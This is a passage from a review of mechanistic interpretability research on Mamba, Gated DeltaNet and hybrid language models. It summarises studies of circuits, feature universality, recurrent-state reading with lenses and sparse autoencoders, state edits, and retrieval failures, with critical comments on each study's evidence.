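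A probe based on the difference between average activations scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. Most other probes also did slightly better on Mamba. In the largest apparent gap, 0.76 against 0.52, the lower figure seems to be a copying error in the paper's summary, because the transformer's scores on the separate tasks average 0.71.

The overall averages are a weak test of hidden knowledge, because on four of the tasks Mamba's own output with Bob in the prompt still scored at least 0.86, which left little for a probe to recover. The four tasks on which both models' own outputs scored below 0.5 are a better test. On those, the same probe averaged about 0.78 on Mamba and 0.76 on the transformer, so it worked about as well on both. A related detector, which flagged Bob prompts by how unusual the probe readings were, did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, against 0.81 to 0.85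 for the transformer).

### A circuit in Mamba-370M

None of these methods explains how a model computes an answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a circuit, the set of components that together carry out one task. They chose a task that other researchers had already analysed in the transformer GPT-2 Small. In a typical prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the text breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is "Lucas", the only name that appears once. Mamba-370M gets about 96% of such prompts right.

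To find which of the 48 layers need to move information between tokens, they first blocked this movement in every layer by giving each layer's convolution, and through it the state, values from a prompt with a different name. They then unblocked one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always chosen first. Layer 15 also appeared in every final set, but layer 0 appeared in only 18% of them. Removing layer 0 altogether still ruined performance, so most of what it does for this task must happen within each position.

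Information about each name entered layer 39's state one token after the name, for instance at the comma after "Isaac". An earlier layer could have moved it there, so the researchers patched the parts of layer 39's convolution separately. The part that mattered was the one that reads the previous token, so layer 39 unexpectedly uses its own convolution to shift the information.

They also tested whether layer 39 represents names linearly, so that changing a name amounts to adding a vector. For each name in each position, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that enter the layer's recurrence. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. In more than 95% of cases, the model changed its answer to match.

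The swap worked well among the three names in the first sentence, even between different positions. It worked much less well between the first sentence and the second, so the vector seems to contain information about whether the name has appeared before. Layer 39's convolution can't supply that information, because in practice it reaches back only two tokens, so some earlier layer must. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not work out how it does so, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into a name.

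Automated circuit-finding tools also worked. One, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers matters, found a sparse set of connections that kept 85.2% accuracy. Cutting every connection in this set from layer 39 to positions other than the last lowered accuracy only to 83.8%, so layer 39 contributes mostly through the last position. This is good evidence that circuit methods can produce results on Mamba, but it covers only one task with single-token names, and a layer that matters under patching isn't necessarily where the model computes the answer.

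### Transcoders for whole blocks

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso hoped that later work would break such circuits into features. A 2026 blog post, *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, begins to do this with transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input, using a wide set of features that are mostly inactive. Analysts can then trace how features in one layer produce features in the next.

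In a transformer, the natural layer for a transcoder to imitate is the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Mamba has no such layer because each of its blocks combines the recurrence with per-position processing, so the post's transcoder imitates a whole block.

If feature j in an early layer has activation z and writes along the direction d, and feature i in a later layer reads along the direction e, then j's contribution to i is

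z × (e · d)

With z = 2 and e · d = 0.3, the contribution is z(e · d) = 0.6, using the same formula as for transformers. To follow a feature back to an earlier token, the method uses hidden attention weights and treats each channel as a separate head.

The demonstration used a four-layer Mamba model trained on simple children's stories. Given "I'm so", the model predicted "excited". When a sentence about eating toast for breakfast came first, it predicted "hungry", and one feature in layer 1 became strongly active. Turning that feature on artificially changed the prediction for "I'm so" alone to "hungry" and made other stories turn to food. The tracing method showed that the feature's main input came from the word "eat", through a single channel of layer 0.

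Two simplifications could cause problems in a larger model. First, the transcoder receives only the vector at the current position, while the real block also uses information about earlier tokens stored in its state. The transcoder can reproduce that information only if it can be guessed from the current vector. Second, the method treats the convolution as if it only rescaled each position. The post calls this a crude approximation that holds when the recurrence does most of the mixing between tokens, but the convolution performs an essential step in the name circuit. Evidence from one feature in a tiny model can't show how often the approximation fails.

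### Do Mamba and transformers learn the same features?

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size with the same training text and tokenizer. Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's feed-forward neurons, and comparing neurons directly gave almost no matches. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, one after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, each with 24,576 features.

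They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature, out of all of them, whose activations correlated most highly with it. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in exact proportion. For example, if a Pythia feature has activations of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2 on five tokens, a Mamba feature with activations of 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 correlates perfectly with it. A Mamba feature with activations of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2 is active on the same tokens, but its correlation is only 0.69 because it is strongest on a different token.

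| What Pythia's features were matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

The last two rows show how much of the mismatch is unrelated to architecture. Retraining the autoencoders on the same model gives somewhat different features, and changing the architecture lowers the correlations only slightly more than changing the random initialization does. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matches also appeared at corresponding depths, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to match one around Mamba's layer 8. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M and got similar but slightly lower correlations.

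The comparison slightly favored Mamba. Mamba had twice as many layers, so each feature was matched against about 590,000 candidates, compared with about 295,000 in the second Pythia, and the best match from a larger pool tends to be closer. The near-perfect matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single token or punctuation mark, which any model of English text would probably need. More complex features usually had best correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features can agree on the theme but differ in strength, as in the example above. Features with best correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

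The autoencoders may also miss rare features, and those could be the ones that differ. Two features that respond to the same text may still come from different computations, and a correlation can't show whether they do.

### Induction, one token late

Wang and colleagues compared the models' computations on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the model predicts B. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads. An early head copies information about A into B's position. At the second A, a later head uses that information to find B and copy it.

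In Mamba-130M, the prediction of B after the second A depended mostly on layer 17. Replacing that layer's state just before the second A with the state from a prompt that had a different token in B's place lowered B's score by 8 to 10 points. The same replacement in layer 20, the next most important layer, lowered it by at most about 2. Working backwards from this result showed that the convolution in layer 17 combines A and B and writes them into the state at the token after B. At the second A, the model then retrieves B from the state.

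Both models thus store a pair and look it up later, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they implement the same algorithm. They acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively, without measuring their similarity. The parts differ, since Mamba uses a convolution in place of the transformer's first attention head and stores the pair one position later. Wang and colleagues saw the same one-token delay in the name task, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had in a larger Mamba, and neither group could explain it.

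Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* that the delay matters to anyone who expects to find a transformer's circuit in a recurrent model. They trained small models on lists of pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by a query such as "C", to which the answer is 3. They then changed the key C in the list, which made the model fail, and restored the original activations entering the second layer, one position at a time.

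In the transformer, restoring the position of the value, 3, brought the probability of the right answer back to 100%. In the best Mamba model, it stayed at about 5%, and only restoring the query brought it back to 90%. Arora and colleagues then looked inside Mamba's first layer and found that its convolution had moved the information to the next key in the list, F. Nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task did this. The test missed it, and suggested that Mamba didn't store pairs at all, because Arora and colleagues had chosen where to look based on the transformer's circuit.

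It is less clear how much Mamba depends on the convolution. Arora and colleagues' models failed to learn the task without it, but *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that a one-layer Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it. Arora and colleagues also found that Mamba could learn without the convolution on a task where a key and its value need not be neighbours. The model then used two layers to store the pair at the value, much as a transformer does. So Mamba seems to usually rely on the convolution, though the recurrence can sometimes replace it. A mechanism found in one Mamba model may therefore depend on the task and the details of the layer as much as on recurrence.

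### Similar geometry by different means

The arrangement of a model's internal vectors may carry over to another architecture even when its mechanism doesn't. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) makes this case with a prediction task. A machine moves at random between five hidden states and prints one of five symbols at each step. The odds of each move and symbol differ from sequence to sequence, and a header at the start of each sequence gives them. To predict the next symbol, a model has to track how likely each hidden state is, and Bayes' rule gives the ideal prediction.

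The researchers measured how far the uncertainty of each model's predictions was from the ideal, in bits. (A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.) On average, Mamba was off by 0.024 bits, the transformer by 0.049, and the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, by 0.411. This doesn't show that Mamba is better at the task than transformers, because Mamba had 3.77 million parameters to the transformer's 2.7 million, and another transformer of about that size, tuned for the task, was off by less than 0.0001 bits.

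The vectors in Mamba's last layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and varied within each cluster according to how uncertain the prediction was. Agarwal and colleagues say that transformers learn the same arrangement by matching queries to keys, while Mamba learns it by selecting what to keep in its state at each step. They suggest that any architecture able to route information by content may converge on this arrangement.

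That goes further than the evidence. The main plots of the transformer's geometry come from a different task, in which the model learns a one-to-one mapping between two sets of symbols. Any model that tracks five hidden states accurately has to tell them apart, so five clusters are not very surprising. A linear probe on Mamba's last layer accounted for only 40% of the variation in uncertainty. The researchers disabled parts of the transformer to see what each one did, but their analysis of Mamba was purely correlational, so it doesn't establish that Mamba uses the clusters.

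### Larger models and hybrids

The early studies, from 2024, used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the circuit and feature studies among them used Mamba models of at most 370 million. Paulo and colleagues excluded a hybrid model because it contained attention. Much of the later work on pure state space models has also used small models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes a search in Mamba models of about 1.4 billion parameters for function vectors, which carry a task such as "give the capital". *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Mamba-130M.

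Researchers have studied hybrids more in 2026. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) applied activation patching to twelve models, both dense and hybrid, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-H. Their prompts require two steps. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to identify Alice as the owner before it can say where the ball is.

The researchers copied the residual stream vector at the final token from one story into another, choosing the stories so that each possible content of the vector would lead to a different answer. In the first story, line 14 states that Alice is in the office. In the second, Alice is in the garden, and line 14 states that Bob is in the kitchen. If the copied vector already contains the answer, the model should favor "office". If it contains "Alice", the model should favor "garden", and if it contains only a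 pointer to line 14, "kitchen".

In Nemotron-H, a vector copied from just before layer 40, the last attention layer, favoured the garden, while one copied from just after it favoured the office. Attention layers accounted for 95% of this conversion from name to answer, although they make up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. Eight heads in layer 40 reproduced nearly all of the effect. This fits earlier findings that a small set of attention heads does the retrieving in transformers, so those findings carry over to the attention layers of a hybrid.

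The recurrent layers instead help carry the name to the attention layer that uses it. When Kale and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with those from a run about Bob, the lookup shifted partly from Alice's location to Bob's in all four hybrids they tested this way. Other studies also find that attention and recurrence play different roles. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 could retrieve exact details only through attention, while the recurrent state largely determined the language of the answer. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that removing attention from Qwen3.5 harmed retrieval more than removing the recurrent layers did, while the reverse was true for ordinary text prediction.

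Kale and colleagues found, however, that in four of seven hybrids, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could look up a fact in their own state. One was Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which NVIDIA made by shrinking Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. The larger model showed no sign of the same lookup, so a mechanism found in one model may not carry over even to a closely related one.

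## What does the recurrent state hold, and can it be read and edited?

A recurrent model's state can retain a concept after it disappears from the residual stream. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) give an example from a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model. Their prompt asks what lies north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. It never mentions Seattle, so they tracked that word through the model with a lens that turns internal vectors into ranked lists of words.

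At the end of "Needle", the lens found Seattle in both the residual stream and the state. While the model read "its northern border", Seattle fell out of the top 100 at every layer of the residual stream but still ranked first in the state of block 28. At the last token, Seattle ranked first in the residual stream again, and the model correctly answered "Canada". An analyst who looked only at the residual stream in the middle of the question would have concluded that the model no longer represented the city.

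The opposite can happen too. When the model was asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never entered the top 100 in the state. The model still gave the right answer, 5. These are selected examples, but they show that an analyst needs to check both the state and the residual stream.

Researchers can steer a model without knowing what any part of its state means. The early experiments on Mamba and RWKV did this by adding a vector to the whole state. Reading the state is harder, and it helps to first understand how a layer writes to it.

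### What one write does

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced the Gated DeltaNet layer that Qwen3.5 uses. Each head keeps a matrix S as its state. For every token, the head computes a key k, a value v and a query q, along with two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. It then updates the state and reads from it:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

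Here oₜ is the head's output, and I is the identity matrix. The product vₜ kₜᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of vₜ times the j-th number of kₜ. It has rank 1, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector, vₜ. Because keys have length 1, multiplying the matrix by a query equal to kₜ returns vₜ, while a query at right angles to kₜ returns zero.

The update is easier to follow in the form that Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026) use in *SPARE*:

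Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

The head first shrinks the whole state by a factor of α. It then looks up the value stored for the new key, compares it with the new value, and adds a correction scaled by β. The new value fully replaces the old one when β = 1, and the stored value moves halfway towards the new one when β = 0.5.

Suppose the state holds the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 2) under the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 1), and α = β = 1. The state returns (3, 1) for that key, so the correction is (2, 0). Afterwards the first key returns (5, 1), and the second still returns (0, 2).

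Mamba-2 has no such correction. It shrinks the whole state by the same factor and then adds the new value. With a factor of 0.9, the first key would return 0.9 × (3, 1) + (5, 1) = (7.7, 1.9), a blend of old and new, and the second key's value would fade to (0, 1.8) even though the new token wrote only to the first key.

The correction helps, but a head can still store only as many fully separate keys as the key has dimensions, which is 128 in Qwen3.5-4B. Beyond that, keys overlap and their values interfere. Yang and colleagues tested 1.3-billion-parameter models on finding one item in a long text. At 8,000 tokens, Gated DeltaNet retrieved a passkey 91.8% of the time and Mamba-2 30.4%. On a version of the task that involved finding a number, both did badly at that length (29.6% and 17.0%).

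Most heads also use only part of their state's capacity. Wan and colleagues measured how many directions were needed to account for 95% of the squared size of each head's 256-by-256 state in a Gated DeltaNet model. Heads typically needed far fewer than 256, though the number varied a lot between them. The small directions still matter, so analysts can't safely ignore them to have fewer to interpret. When Wan and colleagues compressed the states to a quarter of their size, accuracy on four-choice retrieval questions fell from 70.5% to 60.4%.

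At the same size, deleting whole coordinates of the keys and queries left accuracy at 33.2%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. More than half of the gap between the two methods came from letting some heads keep more than others, so the gap is only modest evidence that the stored information lies in directions that combine several coordinates. Still, nothing in ordinary training gives a single coordinate of the state a meaning, although researchers have designed some models in which single coordinates do have meanings.

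### A dictionary of writes

A sparse autoencoder could in principle find the meaningful directions. Sparse autoencoders for the residual stream usually learn features that are vectors, but a Gated DeltaNet head writes matrices. An analyst could flatten the 128-by-128 state into 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on them, but each feature would then be a full matrix, which might blend dozens of separate writes.

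*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) restricts each feature to the shape of a single write. A feature, which Young calls an atom, has the form v wᵀ, where w acts as a key and v as a value, so it takes 256 numbers instead of 16,384. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the state as a sum of up to 32 atoms, each with its own strength. Young trained it on states that Qwen3.5-0.8B produced from 5,000 passages of web text, using a dictionary of 2,048 atoms for each head. In the layer 9 head that Young studied most closely, only 316 atoms were ever active on held-out text.

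Some of the active atoms have recognisable triggers. One responds to punctuation next to the numerals in a list, another to fragments of newly introduced names, and a third to the continuation of factual statements.

Because an atom has the same shape as a write, it can replace one. For the replacement test, Young picked positions where the autoencoder used an atom, and chose the atom with the largest strength. Young then ran the model three times from each position, once with that atom at its learned strength in place of the model's own write, once with no write, and once with a random atom of the same strength. The write here is only the term βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ, so the layer still erased the old value in all three runs. Young compared each run's final predictions with the unedited model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

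At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the learned atom came closer to the unedited model than deletion did. The table gives the median divergence for one head in each of three layers.

| Layer | Learned atom | No write | Random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

Atoms did better than deletion, but that is a weak test, and an atom is still a rough substitute for a write. In layer 9, median divergence was 63% lower with an atom than with deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 it was less than 30% lower. Even in layer 9, the model's top prediction typically changed at about 40% of the positions where an atom replaced the write, compared with 63% to 70% where the write was deleted.

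Young also deleted all the writes at which one large class of atoms was active, across 20 passages, and the model's loss rose by only 0.005 bits per token. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects of single deletions in the table. In layer 9, the special shape of the atoms made almost no difference to the score. An ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state, reduced afterwards to its strongest rank-1 component, beat deletion 91.4% of the time, against 91.3% for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, whose writes Young treats as having a different shape, a matched dictionary did better than the ordinary one (82.9% against 76.3%), and a larger test on the same model gave 88.1%.

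### Predicting what an edit will do

The update rule is linear in the state, which makes the effect of an edit unusually easy to follow. Suppose an analyst adds a small matrix ε v wᵀ to the state, where ε sets its size, and lets the model read on through the same text. The layer's later keys, values and gates come from the layers below, which the edit doesn't touch. The edited and unedited runs therefore make exactly the same later writes, and these cancel when one state is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference D changes at each token by

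Dₜ = αₜ Dₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ)

If the later keys are nearly at right angles to w, the bracket hardly affects D, and the difference just shrinks by α at every token. A query q then reads out ε G (w · q) v, where G is the product of all the α's since the edit. Young's formula for the change in the logit of a token (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) follows from that:

Δℓ ≈ ε G (w · q) (v · u)

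- G is how much of the edit survives until the model reads it.
- w · q is how well the later query matches the atom's key.
- v · u is how well the atom's value matches u, the vector that the model uses to score the token.

For example, suppose ε = 1 and two tokens follow the edit, with α = 0.9 and α = 0.8, so G = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If w · q = 0.5 and v · u = 3, the token's logit should rise by 0.72 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.08.

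The last factor involves the biggest simplification. The vector v passes through the head's output matrix and all the later layers before it affects the logits, and the formula treats that whole path as a rescaling. Young reports that the formula fits the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98. Young describes this in the main text as a prediction with no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G was fitted to the measurements, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. The result therefore supports the form of the equation much more than its ability to predict the size of an effect in advance. The 0.98 figure is also for the model's leading candidates for the next token, and R² fell to about 0.05 for tokens ranked around 50th.

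In a separate experiment that better shows the formula's practical value, Young used it to choose a direction that should raise a given token's logit, and wrote that direction into the state once. The logit rose in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.16.

Stronger edits could change the text that the model generated. Young wrote the chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third. Across all 1,200 trials, which also included common, rare and thematically chosen targets, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25%. That is 300 successes in total, so the edit never produced any of the other targets.

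### Where WriteSAE fails

The method did much worse on a larger model. In the head that Young tested in Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, which is no better than chance. The autoencoder rebuilt the 4B model's states more accurately than the smaller model's, so poor training doesn't explain the result. Young's explanation is that training rewards rebuilding the state, which accumulates many writes, while the test requires an atom to match one of them. In the larger model, rebuilding the state accurately doesn't seem to produce atoms that match individual writes.

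An older DeltaNet model without the gate α shows the same split between matching and replacement even more clearly. Its best-matching atoms lined up almost perfectly with the model's own writes (cosine similarity 0.997), yet replacement succeeded only 48.3% of the time. Young attributes this to the missing gate, because without decay the state reflects the whole history more than the latest write. The missing gate can't be the full explanation, since Qwen3.5-4B has a gate and shows the split too.

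The dictionaries are also unstable. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, the number of atoms of each type stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms had a close match in the new dictionary. If one analyst labels an atom "list punctuation", another who repeats the training may therefore not find that atom.

The logit formula doesn't carry over to Mamba-2 or Qwen3.5-4B. Its R² was slightly negative on both, meaning it predicted worse than always guessing the average change. The edits it suggests had no effect on Mamba-2's output in 3,600 trials. One edit made without the formula did work on Qwen3.5-4B. When Young strengthened the atoms most active at the ends of sentences, line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. A similar attempt to change how often the model used proper nouns failed, apparently because no atom in that head's dictionary distinguished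 them.

### Turning the state into words

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, rather than a learned dictionary, to find which words the state makes the model more likely to output. Other researchers had developed the lens for the residual stream of transformers. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each number in an output would change if each number in the input rose slightly.

Let s be the state of one layer at one token, flattened into a list, and let Z be the sum of the residual stream vectors that leave the last layer at that token and all later ones. The lens for that layer is

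J = average of ∂Z/∂s

where the average runs over many positions in 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. To read a particular state, the analyst multiplies it by J and applies the model's usual final step, which produces a score for every word in the vocabulary.

For example, a state might have two numbers, where raising the first by 1 moves the final vector by (0.5, 0) on average and raising the second by 1 moves it by (0.2, 1). The lens then turns the state (4, 3) into 4 × (0.5, 0) + 3 × (0.2, 1) = (2.6, 3). Unlike a probe, the lens is not trained on labelled examples of the concept. Its weakness is that it uses average effects, and the effect of a given direction in the state may depend heavily on the text.

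Wang and Reid tested the lens on six kinds of task, each with a known intermediate concept that is not the answer, such as Seattle in the Space Needle question. They scored each concept by the best rank it reached in any layer. A rank of first scores 1, tenth scores about 0.5, and anything outside the top 100 scores 0. The table shows the results for Mamba-2. Its second column gives the best result from three lenses on the residual stream (Jacobian, logit and tuned).

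| Task | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, best lens | State | State and residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation between languages | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations in arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
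| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state gave the better reading on all six tasks. The gap between the two Jacobian lenses was largest on typing errors and second largest on order of operations, where the lens scored 0.795 on the state and 0.460 on the residual stream. That comparison somewhat overstates the state's advantage, because the tuned lens reached 0.666 on the residual stream. Scrambling the state's coordinates before applying the lens lowered the arithmetic score to 0.164, so the state's size alone does not explain the result. On poetry, the real state scored 0.101 and the scrambled state 0.049, both too low to be useful.

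Reading both places together usually worked best. The state's advantage was smaller in some of the other models. The state gave the better results on four of the six tasks in one version of Mamba-3, and on five in Mamba-1 and another version of Mamba-3.

To measure how long content stays readable, Wang and Reid gave the models lists of 80 words. Near the end of each list, they counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five in any layer. The average was 7.5 for the state of Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. These counts are a lower limit on what the state holds. When they read only 23 of Mamba-2's layers instead of 63, the count was 3.1. The comparison also leaves out Pythia's attention cache, which holds an entry for every word in the list.

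### Changing what the model reports

The lens also supplies directions for edits. If a is the direction for a source concept and b the direction for a target, the edit that worked best was

x′ = x + |x · a| (b − a)

Here x is the state or the residual stream vector, and x · a measures how strongly x points towards the source concept. The edit uses the absolute value of x · a, so it always pushes x away from the source and towards the target. An earlier method swapped the amounts of the two concepts, which pushes x the wrong way whenever it already leans towards the target.

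In one test, the model had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the edit was meant to replace the member it was about to name with a target. An edit succeeded if the target entered the model's top five predictions. In Mamba-2, editing both the state and the residual stream succeeded in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for swapping. Editing the state alone succeeded in 258, and reversing the direction of those edits reduced the number to zero. Larger edits may explain part of the new method's lead, because Wang and Reid didn't match the sizes.

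The models used the edited concepts much less reliably. In two-step questions, the edit changed the intermediate concept, and the model had to give the answer that follows from the new one. For example, if the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico, the language should change to Spanish. With swapping, the three Mamba models that Wang and Reid tested gave the new answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials. The stronger edit often made a model output the concept itself. When the question asked for a physicist's first name and the edit replaced Einstein with Newton, the right answer was "Isaac", and a model that outputs "Newton" has only repeated the inserted concept.

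Part of the problem is that the Mamba models were weak at these questions even without an edit, answering between 20 and 27 of the 90 correctly. The location of the edit also mattered. In Mamba-3, the stronger edit produced the new answer in 16 of 90 trials when it changed only the state, but in none when it also changed the residual stream, an interference nobody has yet explained.

One experiment also suggests that Mamba-2 may not depend on what the lens reads. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most prominent lens directions from its state, in every layer of the middle half of the network. All 37 of the model's correct answers stayed correct. The information may have survived elsewhere, or the model may not use those directions even though the lens can read them.

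### What the state leaves to attention

In a hybrid, the state and the residual stream don't include the attention layers' cache of keys and values. Wang and Reid's lens did not read this cache when they applied it to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Adding the state improved the reading of the residual stream on only four of the six tasks. Experiments on other hybrids give some idea of what a reading without the cache misses.

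The split described earlier between exact details and the language of the answer comes from an experiment by Afendulev and colleagues. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1 read a text, then erased either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. When looking up items, the models kept 64% to 98% of their usual accuracy with only the cache and none with only the state. When asked to answer in a particular language, they kept 70% to 80% with only the state and about 1% with only the cache.

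The cache contained the instruction to reply in French. When asked which language had been requested, a model with only the cache could answer correctly, but it replied to an ordinary greeting in English. An analyst who found "French" in the cache could therefore easily overestimate its effect on the model's replies.

The state kept something closer to a word list's theme than to its exact words. After a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model that could use only the state wrongly said that "sleep" had been on the list. It made the same mistake with "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". When the models could use only the cache, they rejected both words.

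Erasing half of a model's memory creates a mismatch that may cause some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the fact from the first text in the language requested in the second.

The state does play a part in looking things up, however. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. They ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. Just before the last token, they copied the states of three consecutive recurrent layers from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases.

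Those three layers come just before the attention layer that first finds the value. Copying the states of the two earlier groups of layers tested had no effect, and neither did copying the input to the three layers at the last token. The state thus holds which key to look up, and attention finds the value. This fits both Afendulev and colleagues' experiments and the evidence from Nemotron-H that recurrent layers help carry a name to the attention layer that uses it. Reading the state alone might therefore show that the model is looking up "mango" but not that the answer is "wood".

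The same edit is harder in larger models. In Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the outputs of any single group of recurrent layers failed to redirect the answer. Zeng and colleagues had to replace the outputs of several groups together, which worked in 98% of cases. Yet removing those groups' recurrent computation left accuracy at 100%. An edit can therefore control the answer through a pathway the model doesn't need, since other layers can take over when it is missing.

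### When the state seems empty

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, found that the final state of Mamba-130M worked poorly as a summary of a sentence, even though it had received information from every word. The vectors they took from this state had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 across unrelated sentences. A classifier trained on these vectors to judge whether sentences were grammatical gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences, so its correlation with the right answers was zero. A classifier trained on the layer's outputs, averaged over all the words, reached a correlation of 0.25.

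The state may still hold information about the sentence. Each channel of this model has a state of 16 numbers, and Wagh and Singh averaged them into one before training the classifier, which may have discarded much of the content. Vectors with a high cosine similarity can also differ in useful ways. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number tells them apart. A classifier trained on the same kind of vector also distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones with 79.0% accuracy, which would be impossible if the vectors were all alike. The study covers one small model, so the safer conclusion is that a raw state is a poor summary without something like the model's own readout to interpret it.

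Sometimes, though, the information is missing from the state. Mamba models are bad at looking up a name in a long phonebook. The standard explanation is that a fixed-size state can't hold the whole book, which makes sense when the question comes at the end and the model has to remember every entry. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) put the question first, so the model needed to keep only one number. Two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters still did badly on long phonebooks.

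Writing the word "target" before the correct entry more than doubled the accuracy of NVIDIA's model on long phonebooks. The flag adds nothing to what the model has to remember, so Yarden and colleagues compared the model's internals with and without it to find out what goes wrong.

They first checked whether the model fails to store the number or to retrieve it. In a version of the task with professions instead of phone numbers, they trained probes to read the right profession from the state after the entry had passed. The probes did worse without the flag, and the information appeared only in later layers, so the failure begins with storage.

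The cause seems to be the gate, Mamba's step size Δ, which controls both writing to the state and forgetting. Mamba should give the target's digits a larger step than the digits of other entries, but without the flag the difference was small. When Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the target number's ten digits from the flagged prompt into the unflagged one, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying them the other way lowered accuracy to the unflagged level. Multiplying the gates on those ten digits by a constant could push accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

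The study finds that content is lost and attributes the loss to the gates, not to the size of the state. Opening the gates wider made retrieval nearly perfect, which could not have happened if the state had been too small to hold the number.

The gates go wrong because the information they need arrives too late. Each layer computes its gates from the current token's vector alone, so that vector must already indicate that the entry matches the question. With the flag, a probe could detect the match within one or two layers, but without the flag the signal took nearly ten layers to develop fully, and the gates took several more to reflect it. By then the model had passed some of the early and middle layers where the gates mattered most for accuracy.

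The fix that worked required knowing in advance where the right number was, so it helps identify the cause of the problem but isn't a practical solution. Capacity still matters when the question comes last, because the model processes the entries before anything indicates which one to keep. Gated DeltaNet also computes its gates from the current token, so hybrids such as Qwen3.5 might have the same delay in their recurrent layers, but Yarden and colleagues tested only Mamba-2.

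## Does finding information in a recurrent model show where the computation happens?

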